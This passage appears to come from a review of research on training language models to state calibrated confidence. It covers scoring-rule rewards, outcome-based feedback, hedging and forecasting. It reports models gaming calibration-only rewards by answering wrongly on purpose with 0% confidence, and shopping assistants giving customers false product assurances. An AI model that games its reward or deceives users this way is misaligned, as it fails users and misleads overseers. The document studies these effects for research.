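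A model trained on the squared penalty alone could get a perfect score by choosing an answer sure to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds one point for a right answer. If the model's stated confidence matches its probability p of being right, its expected score is then p − p(1 − p) = p², which is higher for answers more likely to be right. At p = 0.7 the expected score is 0.49, while an answer sure to be wrong, given with 0% confidence, scores 0.

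The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen base model on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several passages. They removed some of the relevant passages so that the model would often have reason to doubt its answer.

| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Calibration error on six other question sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.40 |
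| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Right answers plus squared penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 |

The improvement came mainly from the reward. Asking the model rewarded only for right answers to analyse its uncertainty before stating a number reduced its error on HotpotQA from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the squared penalty had an error of 0.09 even when told to skip that analysis.

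These figures are also evidence against blaming raters for all overconfidence. Assuming the models were overconfident at every level, the base model's average stated confidence was about 93% before any post-training and rose to about 100% after training that rewarded right answers regardless of confidence. That training involved no human preferences, so the rise fits the view that accuracy tests encourage overconfidence.

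Bani-Harouni and colleagues instead used a logarithmic rule, with a reward of log(c) for a right answer and log(1 − c) for a wrong one. The expected reward is also highest at c = p, but the rule punishes false certainty more harshly. At p = 0.7, the expected penalty is 0.61 for stating 70%, 0.69 for 50% and 1.39 for 99%. To keep the model from making mistakes deliberately, they fixed each answer first and trained the model only on the confidence it added.

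On trivia questions, Llama 3's calibration error fell from 0.35 to 0.02, while its accuracy stayed at 63%. Right answers got a higher confidence score than wrong ones 86% of the time, up from 59%. Unlike PPO-M and PPO-C, this training taught the model to distinguish its better answers from its worse ones. The model had already been post-trained as an assistant, so that earlier training had not destroyed the information it needed to make this distinction.

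### Changing only the shape of the reward

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, varied the reward more systematically. They trained three small models with a series of rewards that all made honesty the best policy. Some penalised slight overconfidence less than slight underconfidence, and others did the reverse. The models' average errors generally shifted in the direction that the reward penalised less. Models trained only for right answers were the most overconfident, and confidence fell as the rewards increasingly favoured underconfidence. The exception was one model on a mathematics set, where many answers were in an invalid format.

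A graded change in the reward produced a graded change in behaviour, which is stronger evidence that the reward influences confidence than a single successful remedy would be. The experiment also confirmed that models can cheat when rewarded only for calibration. Models trained this way got almost every question wrong, and some answered "Unknown" with 0% confidence.

With the squared penalty doubled, an honest model's expected reward is p − 2p(1 − p), which is negative whenever p is below 50%, so the model does better by failing on purpose. On the version of HotpotQA with missing passages, accuracy fell from 63% to 53% on easy questions and from 21% to 10% on hard ones. A developer who weights calibration too heavily could therefore teach an assistant to give up on difficult questions.

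Tan and colleagues also connect these rewards with Kalai and colleagues' proposal, which corrects the same incentive to guess by deducting t / (1 − t) points for a wrong answer, where t is a confidence threshold. Suppose a model is scored this way at every threshold and answers whenever its stated confidence is above t. If each score is weighted by 2(1 − t), so that low thresholds count for more, the total equals Damani and colleagues' reward.

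### Feedback after the consequences

Another remedy is to have the same raters judge advice after they learn how it turned out. Once Sah and colleagues' participants learned the truth, they stopped favouring confident advisers who had been wrong. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to training. An assistant advises a customer, played by a language model, on three products whose features the customer can't see. The customer decides what to buy, finds out whether the product has the required feature, and only then judges the advice. In the comparison version, the customer judges the advice immediately.

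To test the results on people, the researchers recruited 200 participants to each shop with one of the two assistants. Participants rated the service before and after learning what they had bought. The usefulness score is −1 for a product without the required feature and 0 for no purchase. For a suitable product, it is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid.

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on feedback after the outcome |
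|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Usefulness of the purchase | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |

Before learning the outcome, people liked the two assistants about equally, so their immediate ratings did not reveal the difference. In one example, the assistant trained on immediate feedback told a customer that two televisions had 8K resolution, while the other correctly said that none did. The shopping assistants that Liang and colleagues later studied in *Machine Bullshit* came from the immediate-feedback version of this training. Their sharp rise in false assurances therefore seems to depend on when people rate the assistant, and isn't an inevitable result of preference tuning.

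The experiment measured honesty about products, not how well an assistant expresses degrees of doubt. It also relied on outcomes that could be simulated. The method removes the incentive to impress the rater, but it can't provide missing evidence. For a claim about the minimum wage, a simulator would have to assume an effect on employment, and the assistant would learn to agree with that assumption.

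### Training words instead of numbers

Most of these methods train an assistant to add a number when asked, but ordinary answers express uncertainty in words. A developer who wants to score "probably" has to decide what probability it conveys. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) matches hedging phrases to a model's confidence using people's average interpretations of common expressions. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) instead uses a group of language models to estimate how confident each hedge sounds, then rewrites finished answers to fit a target. Both methods could improve an assistant's wording, but they don't change the reward, so they provide little evidence about what caused the original wording.

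*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) tests the effect of the reward by comparing two sets of reward values for training a model to insert a marker when it is uncertain.

| Outcome | Earlier reward | Final reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right, no marker | 5 | 5 |
| Right, with marker | 1 | 3.5 |
| Wrong, with marker | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong, no marker | −1 | −2 |

With the earlier values, an answer with probability p of being right has an expected reward of 6p − 1 without the marker and p with it, so the marker raises the expected reward only when p is below 20%. With the final values, the expected rewards are 7p − 2 and 3.5p, so the marker raises the expected reward whenever p is below about 57%. Although the final version also penalised overuse of the marker, the share of answers containing it rose from 40.0% to 57.5%.

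The share of wrong answers with the marker rose from 61% to 76%, but the share of right answers with it rose too, from about 16% to 36%. Much of the change therefore came from a lower threshold for expressing doubt, as expected from the arithmetic, and the model did not get better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The marker is also simpler than ordinary language, which has to distinguish "probably" from "almost certainly".

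Rewards can also lead models to hedge too much. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) trains models to describe images by comparing their claims with the picture, and a model can avoid being marked wrong by qualifying everything. To prevent this, the method allows a number of hedges based on the caption's length, then multiplies the reward by about 0.9 for each extra "probably", "perhaps" or similar phrase, so five extra hedges cut the reward by 39%. The penalty applies whether or not the doubt is justified, so it could teach an assistant to drop accurate hedges on subjects with mixed evidence.

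Even when training an assistant's uncertainty wording succeeds, it may teach only a style of speaking. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a model's hedges may reflect how it has learned to communicate, not how uncertain it is. Scoring rules are safer to apply to numerical confidence than to words. An assistant could show the number beside the word, but users would then see percentages they hadn't asked for.

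### Claims without an answer key

Scoring rules can only be applied to answers that can be marked right or wrong. That is possible for settled claims, such as human-caused warming, but not for open ones, such as the effect of a minimum wage on employment. Training only on settled claims could also make a model overconfident on open ones. If the model judged 95% of the settled political claims correctly, it would learn to state about 95% confidence on political claims, and might do the same on open ones that deserve 60%.

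Testing on forecasts is one way to avoid this problem, because the outcomes eventually become known. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) uses the negative squared error as the reward for predicting real events. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) tried several scoring rules and found that every trained version was better calibrated than the starting model on 965 new questions. *Future-as-Label* (2026) also improved calibration on 293 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus.

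However, forecasts are less useful for claims about causes, and the training can be contaminated. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) points out that a model's pretraining data may contain the answers to resolved questions, in which case the training rewards recall. It recommends testing on questions that were still open during training.

Developers could instead use experts' probabilities as the target. If the experts' average estimate is e and the assistant's stated confidence is c, a penalty of (c − e)² teaches the assistant to state e. Yes-or-no votes wouldn't work because they don't show how sure each expert is. Collecting enough estimates would be difficult, since Damani and colleagues trained on 20,000 questions and few disputed subjects have nearly that many expert surveys. The assistant would also learn any error the experts shared.

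Raters could be told to judge whether an answer's confidence matches the evidence, whatever they think of the claim, but they may be poor judges of that. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims with help from AI advisers. Their Brier score improved from 0.272 to 0.231 after two advisers debated a claim, but worsened from 0.266 to 0.335 after they heard from only one. Always answering 50% would score 0.25, only slightly worse than the judges did after a debate. Raters who see one assistant's answer at a time are closer to the judges who heard a single adviser.

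Rewarding political balance doesn't require an answer key, but balance is a different standard from accuracy. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) rewards answers whose tone falls between a left-leaning and a right-leaning text on the same topic, and acknowledges that any slant in those texts becomes part of what the model learns as balance. When the evidence clearly supports a claim, the midpoint between two political positions could be false balance even if both texts represented their sides perfectly.

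### From neutral questions to political ones

If calibration learned on neutral questions carried over to politics, developers might not need a political answer key. None of these experiments directly tested whether it does. Damani and colleagues found mixed results on other neutral subjects. Training on HotpotQA roughly halved the calibration error on the six other question sets, but left it seven times as high as on HotpotQA. A model trained on mathematics had an error of 0.25 on other subjects, down from 0.45.

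Bani-Harouni and colleagues' training on trivia reduced the error on medical questions from 0.45 to 0.11, but not on common-sense questions, where it went from 0.28 to 0.29. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) used past results to correct models' predictions in three areas of biology. The benefits differed between areas, and the method needs past results from any new kind of experiment before it can be used there. Given these uneven results, developers can't assume that calibration will transfer to questions about immigration.

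Political questions pose an extra difficulty because an assistant may have learned a separate way of answering them. It might give a well-calibrated percentage when asked for one, then open an ordinary answer about the same claim with "this is a complex issue". Scoring-rule training on exam questions doesn't reward it for changing that opening. The training also can't correct mistaken beliefs, so a model could learn to report its internal confidence faithfully and still understate how strong the evidence is.

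Settled claims that remain politically disputed would allow a direct test. Researchers could train two copies of an assistant on the same neutral questions, using a scoring rule for one and rewarding only correct answers for the other. They would then ask both copies about settled political claims and equally well-supported neutral ones, once requesting a percentage and once in ordinary conversation. If the first copy's percentages improved on the political claims but its conversational answers remained just as evasive, calibration would have transferred to its percentages but not to the wording users normally read.
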